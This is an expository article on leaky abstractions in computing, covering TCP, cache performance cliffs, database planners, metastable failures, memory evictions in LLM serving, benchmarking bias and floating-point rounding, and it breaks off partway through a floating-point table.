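# Leaky Abstractions in Computing and the Limits of High-Level Understanding

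## What an abstraction promises and what it means for one to leak

In computing, an abstraction is a simplified account of a system that lets its user ignore how the system works inside. A computer file, for example, lets people open, rename and save their work without knowing where on the disk it is stored, and they usually don't need to know. An abstraction leaks when its user cannot correctly answer a question they care about without knowing the hidden workings. Programmers began using the phrase "leaky abstraction" in the early 2000s, mainly to complain about slow or baffling software, but leaks also occur in computer arithmetic, processor security and hardware that miscalculates. They matter to anyone who has to judge an AI system only from its outputs and logs.

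### Layers, interfaces and contracts

Engineers build computers in layers, each resting on the one below. Serb and Prodromakis (2019), in *A system of different layers of abstraction for artificial intelligence*, illustrate how much detail a single step up discards. A full electrical model of one transistor can have more than 300 parameters. Once a few transistors have been laid out as a logic gate, a designer using that gate needs only a truth table, which lists the output for each combination of inputs, and a file of delays. Nobody could design a modern processor while thinking about each of its billions of transistors.

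The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries web pages and email across the internet, shows the same arrangement at a higher level. It runs on top of the Internet Protocol (IP), which moves small packets of data between machines but doesn't guarantee that they arrive, that they are undamaged or that they stay in order. Eddy's *RFC 9293*, the current TCP standard, says that TCP provides a "reliable, in-order, byte-stream service". The sending machine numbers the bytes, attaches a checksum (a short sum computed from the contents) to each packet and keeps a copy until the receiver acknowledges the data. If no acknowledgement comes in time, it sends the copy again. The receiving machine recomputes the checksum, discards damaged packets and uses the numbers to put the rest in order.

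The interface is the set of operations and outputs through which a user or another program deals with a system. TCP's interface lets a program open a connection, send bytes, read bytes and close the connection. The implementation is the lower-level machinery that carries out these operations. For TCP, this means the numbering, checksums and resending, with IP and the cables underneath. The contract is the set of promises about how the system behaves. TCP's contract is that bytes arrive unchanged, in order, with none missing. Engineers write down part of a contract, and users assume the rest. For example, many programmers assume that TCP is also quick, though its standard sets no deadline for delivery.

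For the purpose of discussing leaks, a person has a high-level understanding of a system if they can predict what they care about from the interface's description alone. Someone who has never heard of packets can understand TCP in this sense if they only want to predict which bytes will arrive.

### From Parnas to Spolsky

Parnas (1972) argued for hiding implementations well before people began to complain about the practice. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules, the parts that one person or team writes. The program takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by moving the first word to the end, and lists all the rotations alphabetically. In the conventional design, each module handled one step of the work, and the modules shared tables in memory. In Parnas's alternative, each module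 hid one design decision from the others, such as how to store the lines in memory. Both versions work, and the finished programs might be identical, but changing the storage format requires changes to every module in the first design and only one in the second.

Parnas called his criterion "information hiding" and wanted each module's interface "to reveal as little as possible about its inner workings". He faulted his own design for fixing the order of the rotations, because users didn't need it and it ruled out some implementations. He also warned that the new design could run much less efficiently than the old, since control would constantly pass back and forth between modules. He treated this as a problem for better programming tools to solve.

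Twenty years later Gregor Kiczales, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, argued that there was a deeper problem. In his 1992 paper *Towards a New Model of Abstraction in Software Engineering*, long passages of which are reproduced on the website Embedded Artistry, he wrote that implementations often cannot stay hidden because their performance is noticeable from outside. His example is a spreadsheet. A programmer could build one easily by having the computer's window system open a small window for every cell, since windows already display text and respond to clicks. The program would be correct but quite possibly too slow to use. The window system's designers had to choose between heavy windows, which each store a lot of data, and light ones, and designers almost always choose heavy ones.

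In a conference talk, Kiczales (1994) called these choices "mapping dilemmas" and said that the abstraction barrier "locks in but doesn't really hide" what the implementer decided. Programmers whose needs don't fit the decision either rewrite the layer or contort their code to suit an implementation they aren't supposed to know about. Kiczales had been one of them. He estimated that an implementation of the programming language CLOS could fit in 10 to 20 pages, but his own, which had to be fast, ran to 350, and he attributed a couple of hundred of those to such problems. He proposed a second interface, separate from the ordinary one, that would let users adjust the implementation without taking it over.

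The programmer Joel Spolsky introduced the name and the law in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), published on his website, Joel on Software: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is TCP, which he compares to a company that promises to deliver actors from Broadway to Hollywood, in order and in perfect condition, using only unreliable cars. The company checks each arrival and sends an identical twin to replace anyone missing. If a highway closes, it reroutes the cars, and the directors in California notice only that the actors arrive more slowly. TCP similarly resends lost data, but resending doesn't help if the network cable is severed.

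Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". In his example, C++ trainees can start with the language's convenient text strings until they try to join two literal pieces of text with a plus sign. The program fails, and the teacher has to explain the older, lower-level strings. This is a trainer's experience rather than a measurement of how long people take to learn, and it doesn't show how many of the lower layers a programmer has to learn.

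### Two internal states behind one visible state

Spolsky gave examples of leaks but no exact definition. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 2020) supplies most of what a definition needs. A specification describes the state that the user can see and the steps that may change it. The implementation has far more state, much of it invisible to the user, and what Lampson calls an abstraction function maps each internal state to the visible state it represents. Many internal states map to the same visible state, which makes the abstraction simpler than the implementation.

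Let f be this function and c an internal state. The implementation is correct if, whenever it can move from c to c′, the move from f(c) to f(c′) is either a step the specification allows or no change at all. Resending a packet in TCP passes this test because it changes the internal state but leaves the visible state, f(c), unchanged.

A user may care about a question that has an answer in each internal state. The user can work out the answer from the visible state if all internal states that share that visible state also share an answer. The abstraction leaks with respect to that question if the system can reach two internal states c₁ and c₂ that have different answers but f(c₁) = f(c₂).

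Suppose a program is receiving the word HELLO over TCP, one letter per packet. It has read HELL, and the other machine has just sent the O. A packet takes 40 milliseconds to arrive, and the sender resends any packet that isn't acknowledged within one second. The O may be on its way, or an overloaded router may have dropped it.

| Internal state | Visible state | Which letter comes next? | Will it come within 100 ms? |
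|---|---|---|---|
| Packet in transit | HELL read, connection open | O | Yes, after 40 ms |
| Packet lost | HELL read, connection open | O | No, after 1,040 ms |

The abstraction leaks the letter's arrival time but not its identity. Inspecting the sender's TCP software would not reveal the difference between the two cases for the first 80 milliseconds, before an acknowledgement could have come back. Under Eddy's standard, the software records which bytes it has sent and which the receiver has acknowledged, and during that time the record is the same in both cases. The difference is one layer down, in the network.

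The definition requires only that both states can occur, no matter how often. On a good link, the second may be so rare that a sensible user ignores it. Lampson notes that timing guarantees are often probabilistic, and the best a designer can do is monitor the delays and report the unexpected ones.

### Leaks and bugs

TCP's contract sets no time limit on the network, so the lost packet does not violate it, even if the O in HELLO takes a second to arrive. Delivering HELOL would be a bug, because TCP promises to keep the data in order. According to Lampson, code is in theory correct if the specification allows all of its visible behaviour, and incorrect otherwise. A tester can therefore look for bugs by comparing the code's behaviour with the specification. To look for leaks, the tester also needs a list of what the user wants to know, which the specification does not contain.

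Lampson's distinction between safety and liveness helps show how a system can keep its contract and still be useless. A safety specification rules out bad events, and a liveness specification requires that something good eventually happens. Code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. In-order delivery is a safety property, so a connection over a severed cable satisfies it by delivering nothing. Even a liveness guarantee is of limited use, because "eventually" sets no deadline and most people want a result within a couple of seconds.

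Whether a failure is a leak or a bug sometimes depends on which text counts as the specification. TCP's checksum is a 16-bit sum of the data, taken two bytes at a time, so the order of the byte pairs does not affect it. If a faulty router swaps two pairs, the checksum still matches and the receiver accepts damaged text, even though both machines have followed the standard. This is a bug if the specification is the one-word summary "reliable", but a leak if it is the full procedure.

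Assumed contracts also cause trouble, because a program can depend on behavior that nobody specified. Lampson recalls a fairly popular Windows 3 application that, because of a programmer's mistake, passed a routine an address pointing at leftover data in memory. The routine altered that data and returned, and nobody noticed. Under Windows 95 the bad address had a different value, and the application crashed. The fix was a special check in the operating system for that one application.

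### Leaks of cost, value, secrets and faults

In a performance leak, the result is correct, but the time, memory or bandwidth needed to produce it depends on the implementation. The late O and Kiczales's spreadsheet are both examples. Specifications seldom cover running time, as Lampson points out, and an application can suddenly become much slower when somebody changes the code in a layer beneath it.

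In a leak of value, the answer itself varies even though nothing has failed. Lampson mentions a sine routine whose specification omits its accuracy, so two libraries may both meet the specification and return different digits. He separates such important omissions from mere leakiness, which he calls a matter of judgment. Under the definition above, both are leaks, because importance depends on the user's question. TCP has a small leak of value that confuses beginners. Its contract fixes the order of the bytes but not how many a program gets from each read. HELLO may arrive whole one time and as HEL and LO the next, and a program that treats every read as a complete message will mishandle the split message.

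An abstraction can also leak secrets, when its implementation reveals information the user wants to keep from outsiders. *Non-Leaking Concurrent Objects* (Attiya, Oshman and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction built on a max register, a shared piece of memory from which any participant can read the largest number written so far. The register can return the correct highest bid every time and still expose the losing bids through the mechanism that coordinates simultaneous bids. Secrets can also leak through side channels, which are measurable physical effects that reveal what the interface was meant to hide. Lampson lists running time, power consumption and sound among them. Processor timing has become the best-known case. He advises anyone who cares about side channels to share no resources.

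A fault leaks when something breaks in a lower layer and the layer above fails to contain it. The chewed cable is a simple example. A less obvious one is a connection that goes quiet. The other machine may have nothing to send, or it may have lost power, and according to Eddy's standard, TCP has no inherent means of detecting whether the other end is still alive. Spolsky describes a case from Unix administration in which some users kept their home folders on a remote server, including a small file with instructions for forwarding their mail. When the server went down, the mail program treated the file as if it did not exist and did not forward the messages, and a few of them disappeared.

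A problem at one layer can become a different kind of problem at the layers above it. A lost packet is a fault at the IP layer, but TCP resends it, so the user experiences a delay instead, which is usually a good tradeoff.

### Whether the law has any content

One objection to Spolsky's wording is that nothing could refute it. A defender can dismiss any abstraction that does not leak as trivial, and the phrase "to some degree" covers even a minute leak. Every computation takes some time and electricity, so a defender can always find a leak, and a law this loose gives engineers no guidance.

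Jeff Atwood's Coding Horror post *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* opens with a passage that calls the law "overly dogmatic" and offers big-integer arithmetic as a counterexample. Processors multiply integers of a fixed size, commonly 64 binary digits. A big-integer library uses that operation to multiply integers of any length, and the product is the same however the processor multiplies. The passage accepts that the law is otherwise true but says it misses the point, because nobody could maintain large software without abstractions. Atwood's own view is close to Spolsky's. In his tests, one database request for 48 whole posts took 827 milliseconds. He calculated that requesting their identification numbers and then each post separately would take 404. He concludes that virtually all good abstractions fail somewhere and that programmers should ask whether they are better off with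 one than without it.

The big-integer example refutes the law for one question but not for others. The abstraction does not leak if users only want to know the product, as long as the memory lasts. It does leak if they want to know how long the multiplication will take, because that depends on the processor and the library's method, neither of which appears in the contract. Somebody who times the multiplication might also learn something about the numbers, which matters when they are cryptographic keys. Whether an abstraction leaks therefore depends on which questions users need it to answer. Once those questions are stated, finding two internal states that look alike through the abstraction but give different answers proves a leak, and proving that no such pair exists rules one out.

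Attiya and colleagues construct proofs of this kind for objects shared by several processes, or running programs. An implementation is non-leaking for a chosen set of facts if a process can infer any of them from its own observations only when the abstract object would also have allowed the inference. They say a process can infer a fact when the fact holds in every possible run that would have looked the same to that process. An implementation that is non-leaking for a set of facts is also non-leaking for every subset.

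What counts as a leak depends on the abstract object being implemented. Suppose a process draws the number 5 from a shared counter and later another process draws 8. The counter's specification implies that somebody drew 6 and 7, so an implementation that reveals those draws leaks nothing. But if a process reads 5 from a max register and later reads 8, the specification doesn't imply that anyone wrote 6 or 7, so an implementation that reveals such writes is leaking information.

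Attiya and colleagues build a max register, with an upper limit on its values, that reveals nothing about other processes' operations beyond what the specification implies. They also prove that this is impossible for a max register without a limit if its components have finitely many states and every operation must finish regardless of what the other processes do. Their stacks and queues provide a weaker guarantee: a process may learn that an operation took place, but not what it contained. Their model does not include clock time, so these results do not cover timing.

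The law is therefore false as a claim about every set of questions, but the impossibility proof shows that some leaks will remain however good the engineering is. The law is much more plausible for the broad sets of questions that working programmers have, and Kiczales gives the best reason to believe it. Whoever implements a general-purpose layer must make choices that suit some users and hurt others, and those choices affect performance. This explains why leaks recur, whereas Spolsky listed cases. Lampson also thinks leaks are unavoidable in general, but adds that they are not always bad, since users sometimes need access to the internals to make their programs fast.

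Designers can also close a particular leak by adding detail to the description. For example, a logic gate comes with a delay file, so a designer can look up how long the gate takes without going back to the 300 parameters. Lampson observes that a specification can cover delays, failures and resource use in the same way. But this makes the specification longer, and a specification is useful because it is short.

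Spolsky's claim about learning also depends on what a person has to predict, because that determines how many layers they need to understand. John D. Cook's *Leaky abstractions and hockey stick learning curves* (2009) advises programmers who wonder how many layers to study to keep going down until their abstractions no longer leak. Someone running a website will eventually need to know that packets get lost, but will probably never need to know the physics of a transistor. Below the layers they need, abstractions save them learning time as well as working time.

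## Equivalent programs that run at very different speeds

Two programs are equivalent under a contract if both return the promised results for every input, even if one takes many times as long as the other. Swapping two loops, rewording a database query or sending requests to different servers can make a program several times slower without changing its results. The most troublesome cases are performance cliffs, where a small change in input or settings causes a sudden, large loss of speed.

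### Why contracts leave out time

A contract about results can be short because the results don't depend on the machine. A sorting routine returns the same list on a phone as on a server, but its running time depends on the processor, the amount of data, how memory holds that data and what other programs are running. It can even depend on the values, since some processors are far slower at arithmetic on numbers extremely close to zero. A promise to finish in 10 milliseconds would have to list all these conditions, and the routine's author controls almost none of them.

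Such a promise would also restrict later changes. Parnas wanted to hide implementations so that programmers could replace them, but the promise could rule out a replacement that meets every guarantee about results and is faster for most users, because it is slower for a few.

Contracts that mention performance usually give the number of steps. A manual may say that finding an item in a sorted list of a million takes about 20 comparisons. That is true on every machine, but the time each comparison takes can vary fiftyfold, depending on where the processor finds the data.

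### A table with one row too many

Main memory is much slower than a processor, so processors have caches, small fast memories that keep copies of recently used data. When a program reads a number, the processor checks whether the cache has a copy. If it does, the read is a hit and takes a few cycles, or ticks of the processor's clock. Otherwise the read is a miss, and the processor fetches a whole line of data from main memory, which is typically the number and seven neighbours. It puts the line in the cache and, if the cache is full, discards another line to make room. Most programs reuse data and read neighbouring items together, so most reads are hits. The program receives the same value either way, but anyone who can time the read can tell a hit from a miss. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks use this timing difference to extract secrets.

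Suppose a cache holds 8,192 lines of eight numbers each and always discards the line that has gone unused the longest. A hit takes 4 cycles and a miss takes 200. A program looks for the largest number in a table with 1,000 columns. The table is stored row by row, so each line contains eight adjacent numbers from one row. If the program reads along the rows, it misses on the first number in each line and hits on the other seven. The average time is (200 + 7 × 4) / 8 = 28.5 cycles per number, however many rows there are.

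Reading down the columns finds the same number, but the program reads from a cache line in every row before it returns to any of them. With 8,192 rows, the lines just fit in the cache. The program misses throughout the first column and hits throughout the next seven, so the average is again 28.5 cycles. With 8,193 rows, the last row's line displaces the first row's, which has gone unused the longest and which the program needs next. Fetching the first row's line again displaces the second row's, just before the program needs it. This continues down the rows, so every read misses and the average is 200 cycles.

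At 3 billion cycles per second, the search takes 0.08 seconds for 8,192 rows and 0.55 seconds for 8,193. Adding one row makes the table about 0.01% larger, but the search takes about seven times as long. The discard rule causes the entire slowdown. If the cache had kept 8,191 of the lines and alternated the other two in the last place, the average would have stayed close to 28.5.

Real processors have several features that make this slowdown more gradual and less severe. In most caches, a line's address determines a small group of places where it can go. Suppose the 8,192 places form 1,024 groups of eight, and neighbouring lines in memory belong to neighbouring groups. The extra row then overfills only one group, so only the nine rows that share it miss every time. Each further row overfills another group until, at 9,216 rows, every read misses. Most processors also have a larger, slower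 cache behind the small one. If a read from it takes 40 cycles, the first read of each line takes 200 cycles and the other seven take 40 each, an average of 60.

| Cache | 8,192 rows | 8,193 rows | 9,216 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any line can go anywhere | 28.5 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,024 groups of eight places | 28.5 | 28.7 | 200 |
| Any line can go anywhere, with a larger cache behind | 28.5 | 60 | 60 |

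(Average cycles per number, reading down the columns.)

Processors can also detect a regular pattern of reads and fetch lines in advance, and they can wait for several misses at once. A program therefore seldom waits the full 200 cycles for every miss. Some compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, swap the loops themselves when they can prove the result won't change.

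Grouping causes even more misses for some tables. If the table has 1,024 columns instead of 1,000, each row is exactly 128 lines long, and the lines in any one column fall into only eight of the 1,024 groups. Reads start to miss at 65 rows, and by 72 rows every read misses. Programmers who know about this add eight unused numbers to the end of each row, which spreads the lines over all the groups again.

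### Queries and hash tables

Databases hide even more of the procedure than processors do. A query describes the rows the user wants, and a part of the database called the planner decides how to find them. Suppose a shop has 10 million orders stored in 100,000 blocks on disk. To find one customer's orders, the planner can choose to scan every block or to use an index, a sorted list that gives the location of each customer's orders. For a customer with 50 orders, the index leads to at most 50 blocks. For a reseller with 2 million orders, following the index one order at a time could require 2 million block reads, 20 times as many as a scan.

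The planner chooses a plan by estimating how many rows will match. At around 100,000 matches the two plans take about the same time, so a small error there does little harm. Serious slowdowns occur when the estimate is very inaccurate, for instance because the database last gathered its statistics before the reseller joined.

The wording of a query can also affect its speed. A user who wants the orders from 1 March can select those with a time between midnight that day and the following midnight, or have the database compute the date of each order and compare it with 1 March. Both queries return the same rows, but many databases can use an ordinary index on the time only for the first, and scan the whole table for the second.

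A hash table, which most programming languages provide for looking things up by name, can also slow down dramatically, but for a different reason. A formula called a hash function turns each name into a slot number, and the table stores the item in that slot. If the names spread evenly, a lookup takes one or two comparisons whether the table holds a hundred items or a million, so programmers call this constant-time lookup. If 100,000 names all land in the same slot, a simple hash table searches them one by one, averaging about 50,000 comparisons per lookup. Building the table takes about 5 billion comparisons, because the program checks each new name against all the earlier ones.

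This seldom happens by accident, but an attacker who knows the hash function can choose names that collide and tie up a web server with one modest request. Python and several other languages now mix a secret random number into the hash function for text so that outsiders can't predict the slots. "Constant time" described the behavior for typical names, though many programmers had read it as a guarantee.

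### Overload that outlasts its cause

Deleting the extra row from the table restores the speed at once, but large online services can stay overloaded for hours after the original cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes these overloads as metastable failures.

Suppose a service can handle 100 requests per second and receives 80. Its clients wait one second for an answer before retrying, and make at most three attempts. The service freezes for ten seconds. When it resumes, more than 2,000 requests are waiting, which is over 20 seconds of work. It handles them in order, so each answer arrives long after the client has stopped waiting. New requests also time out, so clients send each one three times. The service now receives 240 requests per second, and the queue keeps growing even though the freeze is over and real demand is still 80. To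 recover, the operators must discard the queue or cut demand below about 33 requests per second, so that three attempts per request add up to less than 100.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues call a service vulnerable if it can handle its load only as long as nothing temporarily overloads it. Operators deliberately run services this way because it is cheaper. In one example, a database can answer 300 requests per second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 per second, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

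Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 failures that looked metastable, and added one from inside Twitter. Retries kept more than half of the reported failures going. Engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configuration changes and undetected bugs, helped trigger about 45%, and load spikes about 35%. The longest failure, at IBM, lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by turning work away. The reports were often vague, so the classification is partly a matter of judgment, and companies tend to publish reports only on their worst failures. The survey therefore can't show how common metastable failures are among all failures. But at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, they accounted for at least 4 of the 15 major outages in the preceding decade.

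AWS had another such failure in October 2025. A timing bug in its automation erased the address record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), engineers had restored the address information by 2:25 a.m., but the system that manages AWS's physical servers did not recover. That system must hold a short-term lease on a server before it can start new virtual machines there, and many leases had expired during the outage. There were so many to renew that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting the management machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 the system had leases on all the servers. This fits the definition of a metastable failure, though AWS calls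 it "congestive collapse."

These failures can be very hard to trace when they cross layers. Facebook's *Solving the Mystery of Link Imbalance* describes one that its engineers could not explain for more than two years. Several cables connected each pair of network switches, and a formula in the switches normally spread the traffic evenly by assigning each connection to one cable. Sometimes, though, most of the busy connections ended up on the same cable, which dropped packets while the others sat idle. The switches could not control which connections the servers used, and the servers had no information about the cables.

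The engineers eventually realised that delays at the switches were affecting which connections the servers reused. Each server kept a pool of open connections to the databases, reused whichever had returned to the pool most recently and closed any that stayed idle for ten seconds. When somebody logged in after a long absence, a server might send 50 or 100 queries at once. Queries on the crowded cable finished last, sometimes by only a couple of milliseconds, so their connections went to the top of the pool and the server used them first the next time. Hundreds of servers did this at once and kept the slow cable full. The engineers fixed this by making servers reuse the connection that had been idle the longest. Each layer had seemed to work correctly, and the engineers found the fault only when they looked at timing, which the interfaces between the layers left out.

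### Language-model servers

The servers that run large language models have similar problems with memory. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The server keeps intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache in the memory of its graphics processing unit (GPU). The model therefore doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step, but the cache grows as the text gets longer. When memory runs out, the server evicts a request, meaning it deletes the request's stored results and has to recompute them later.

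*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) reports a case similar to the table with 8,193 rows. An AI agent calls a model, uses a tool such as a web search, and then calls the model again with the accumulated text. The serving system treats the calls as unrelated, so when memory is short it may discard the agent's text during the tool call, even though the next call will need it. In the tests, adding load could make the system process fewer input tokens per second, because it had to recompute what it had discarded.

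*Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a server can get stuck in a cycle of evictions. In one example, the server's memory holds 24 tokens, and each request has two input tokens and needs three output tokens. Including space for the next token, a request takes up 3 tokens of memory in its first step, 4 in its second and 5 in its third, and then leaves. If two requests are at each stage, they fill the memory, using 2 × (3 + 4 + 5) = 24 tokens, and two finish at every step.

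But suppose the server starts with eight new requests, which also use 24 tokens. At the next step they need 32, so the server evicts two. The remaining six then need 30, and the server evicts 1.2 more (the model allows fractions). The last 4.8 finish together, the memory empties and the server admits another eight. The server averages 1.6 completed requests per step instead of 2.

The better arrangement is unstable. A finishing request frees 5 tokens, and a new one needs only 3, so a slightly larger group of requests makes room for an even larger group to follow it. The paper proves that if all requests are the same size and some are always waiting, the server ends up in the worst cycle from almost any starting point. The loss is 20% in this example and approaches 50% as outputs become long relative to inputs. An operator who calculates capacity from the eviction-free arrangement will therefore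 overestimate it. In one simulation with random arrivals, that calculation gave a capacity of 1.64 requests per step, but the queue kept growing when only 1.40 arrived per step, because the server was completing 1.00.

In an experiment with 60,000 requests on two real GPUs, changing which requests each GPU handled raised throughput from an average of 2,998 requests per second to 3,911, with the same workload and hardware. At first, one GPU handled requests for 5 or 10 tokens of output and the other handled requests for 6 or 12. When both GPUs received all four lengths, fewer requests finished at the same moment, and evictions fell by 97.7%. The outputs were far shorter than most chatbot answers and requests were always waiting, so the gain in ordinary service may be smaller.

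### Speed that depends on irrelevant settings

If speed depends on so many hidden details, measuring it takes more than timing a program. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) asked a routine question, whether the compiler gcc produces faster programs at its optimization level O3 than at O2. Using 12 standard benchmark programs, they varied two settings that should not affect the result. One was the size of the Unix environment, a block of text settings that the system passes to every program, which they enlarged by lengthening a setting the programs never used. The other was the order in which the build tools joined the pieces of each program.

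They divided the running time at O2 by the running time at O3, so a ratio above 1 means that O3 is faster. For the program perlbench, the ratio ranged from 0.92 to 1.10 across 33 joining orders on an Intel Core 2 processor. For another program, lbm, it ranged from 0.88 to 1.09 as the environment grew. A researcher could honestly report that O3 slows lbm down by 12% or speeds it up by 9%, depending on the length of an unused piece of text.

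Most of the programs varied less. On the Core 2, the median gap between a program's highest and lowest ratios was 0.02 for joining order and 0.01 for environment size. On the older Pentium 4, the gaps were 0.08 and 0.04. These gaps are still large compared with published improvements. Mytkowicz and colleagues reviewed 88 conference papers with experimental evaluations and found a median reported speed-up of 10%. None of the papers dealt adequately with this kind of bias.

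The environment affects speed because the system loads it into memory ahead of the program's local variables. A longer environment moves those variables to different addresses, and the processor handles some addresses faster than others. Mytkowicz and colleagues confirmed this by fixing the variables' starting address. The effect of environment size then disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment into another part of its memory.

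Another common assumption is that a program reaches a steady speed if it runs long enough. Java, JavaScript and many other languages run on virtual machines with just-in-time compilers. The virtual machine starts by running a program slowly, identifies the parts that run most often and translates them into fast machine code. Researchers usually discard the early measurements as warm-up and report the rest as the program's peak speed.

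Barrett, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold*, tested this assumption under conditions that should have favoured it. They ran six small, widely studied programs on seven virtual machines, although not every combination worked. Each run repeated a program's task 2,000 times, and they made 30 runs of each combination. They rebooted the computer before every run, kept its temperature consistent and shut down its network connections. They used three computer set-ups, two with Linux and one with OpenBSD, and detected shifts in speed with a statistical method.

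At most 43.5% of the combinations of program and virtual machine consistently reached a steady peak speed, and on OpenBSD 30.0% did. Some runs got slower over time and others never settled. The most common problem was inconsistency, where the same program on the same computer warmed up properly in one run and slowed down or failed to settle in the next. Barrett and colleagues investigated two of the virtual machines and found that compilation and garbage collection (the automatic clearing of unused memory) explained only some of the odd behaviour.

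Individual runs did better than these figures suggest, because one bad run out of 30 was enough to make a combination inconsistent. Between 72% and 86% of runs behaved well, depending on the computer. The method could also count a shift of little more than a millisecond per repetition as a slowdown. The experiment is strong evidence against discarding the first few measurements and trusting the rest, but weaker evidence of how much time users lose.

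### Managing cliffs without knowing every layer

Programmers deal with performance cliffs every day, though few of them know how a processor chooses which cache line to discard. They use profilers to see where a program spends its time, and many profilers can also read the processor's count of cache misses. For the table with 8,193 rows, a profiler would identify the loop that reads the numbers and show that almost every read misses the cache. To fix the problem, the programmer needs to know that memory arrives in lines and that the table is stored row by row, but not the cache's size or discard rule.

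Query-plan viewers similarly show the steps in a query's plan and often compare the estimated number of rows with the actual number. Someone who sees an estimate of 50 rows and an actual count of 2 million can update the statistics without reading the database's code, but they need to know what an index is and when a scan is faster than using one.

Worst-case guarantees require the least knowledge from programmers. Java's standard hash table now reorganises an overcrowded slot as a balanced tree, so finding one name among 100,000 takes about 17 comparisons even when they all collide, provided the names have an order. A programmer can rely on this without knowing what a tree is. But such guarantees cover only the number of steps. Both ways of reading the 8,193-row table take 8,193,000 reads, so counting steps would not reveal the sharp drop in speed.

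Iyer, Argyraki and Candea, in *Performance Interfaces for Network Functions*, propose that code come with a short description of how it performs, alongside the usual description of what it does. Their tool, PIX, extracts these performance descriptions automatically, and they evaluated it on 12 programs that process network traffic, several of them in commercial use. Iyer, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for Performance Interfaces for Hardware Accelerators*, argue that specialised chips need such descriptions even more, because speed is the only reason to use these chips, and using one badly can slow a system down.

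Profilers and plan viewers only measure runs that somebody has made. A team that tests its program with 8,000 rows will see nothing wrong, and its members need some idea of how the cache works to think of trying 8,193. Metastable failures are even harder to anticipate, because a vulnerable service looks healthy until something overloads it. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable. The engineer builds the model step by step, so they need to know the service's configuration and how it behaves under load.

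Sometimes users can't get the knowledge they need. Mytkowicz and colleagues tried to find out why the environment affected perlbench. They compared the fastest and slowest settings using 340 of the processor's event counts, and 42 of these differed by more than 25%. The count of reads that the processor had delayed, for example because of an earlier write, was ten times as high in one setting as in the other. To confirm that these delays were the cause, they needed to know which reads were waiting, but the processor's tool for locating events in a program did not cover delayed reads, so they could say only that the delays were probably responsible.

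They were still able to answer the original question without knowing the cause, by measuring perlbench in 484 combinations of environment size and joining order. O3 made it faster by an average of 0.7%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. That settles whether O3 helps on average across those combinations on that machine, but O3 may still make perlbench slower in a particular combination.

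## Floating-point arithmetic and its departures from real numbers

Changing a compiler's optimisation level can change the results of a program that computes with fractions, though it should affect only the program's speed. This can happen without any hardware bug, because computers usually approximate real numbers with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent, and they round the result of almost every operation. A programmer who expects the rules of algebra to hold is assuming much more than IEEE 754, the 1985 standard for floating-point arithmetic, guarantees.

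### Storage and rounding

The usual 64-bit format has one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits after the binary point. An ordinary number has the value ±1.m × 2ᵉ, where m is the 52 digits and e lies between −1022 and 1023. The leading 1 is the same for every such number, so the computer doesn't store it. Counting that 1, the number has 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones.

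In the 64-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ between 1 and 2, and it doubles at each power of two. Just above 2⁵³, roughly 9 × 10¹⁵, the gap is 2, so the format cannot represent odd integers there. The textbook chapter *Numeric Errors* (2025) includes a program that adds 1 to a 32-bit floating-point counter until the counter stops changing. The 32-bit format has 24 significant bits, so the counter stops at 16,777,216 (2²⁴).

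IEEE 754 makes a precise promise about addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. The result must be the one the processor would get by working out the exact answer and then rounding it to the nearest number in the format. If r stands for rounding, the computed sum of x and y is

r(x + y) = (x + y)(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The same formula holds for the other operations unless the result is too large for the format or extremely close to zero. If the exact answer lies halfway between two floating-point numbers, the processor rounds to the one whose last binary digit is 0. Goldberg (1991), in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, explains this choice with three-digit decimals. If halves were always rounded up, adding 0.555 to 1.00 and then subtracting it would give 1.01, and repeating this would give 1.02,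 1.03 and so on. Rounding halves to an even digit gives 1.00 every time.

Each operation has only one correct result, so two machines that follow the standard agree to the last bit. The rule also makes some surprising facts provable. For example, dividing a whole number below 2⁵² by 10 and then multiplying by 10 always restores the original number, even though most tenths have no exact binary form.

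The standard Goldberg describes does not extend this guarantee to functions such as sines and exponentials. He gives the example of entering e^1.626 in a four-digit table. To five digits, the value is 5.0835. More careful calculation gives 5.08350, then 5.083500, then 5.0835000, and nobody can know in advance how many digits are needed to decide between 5.083 and 5.084. Implementers have therefore made their own choices. In *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, Monniaux (2008) computed the sine of 14,885,392,687, which is extremely close to a multiple of π. A Pentium 4's built-in instruction returned 1.671 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a widely used Linux library returned 1.480 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 11.5% less.

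### Three short calculations

One tenth has no finite binary form, just as one third has no finite decimal form, so the computer stores the nearest number it can represent. The same is true of 0.2 and 0.3.

| Expression | Value in the computer, to 20 decimal places |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10000000000000000555 |
| 0.2 | 0.20000000000000001110 |
| 0.3 | 0.29999999999999998890 |
| 0.1 + 0.2 | 0.30000000000000004441 |

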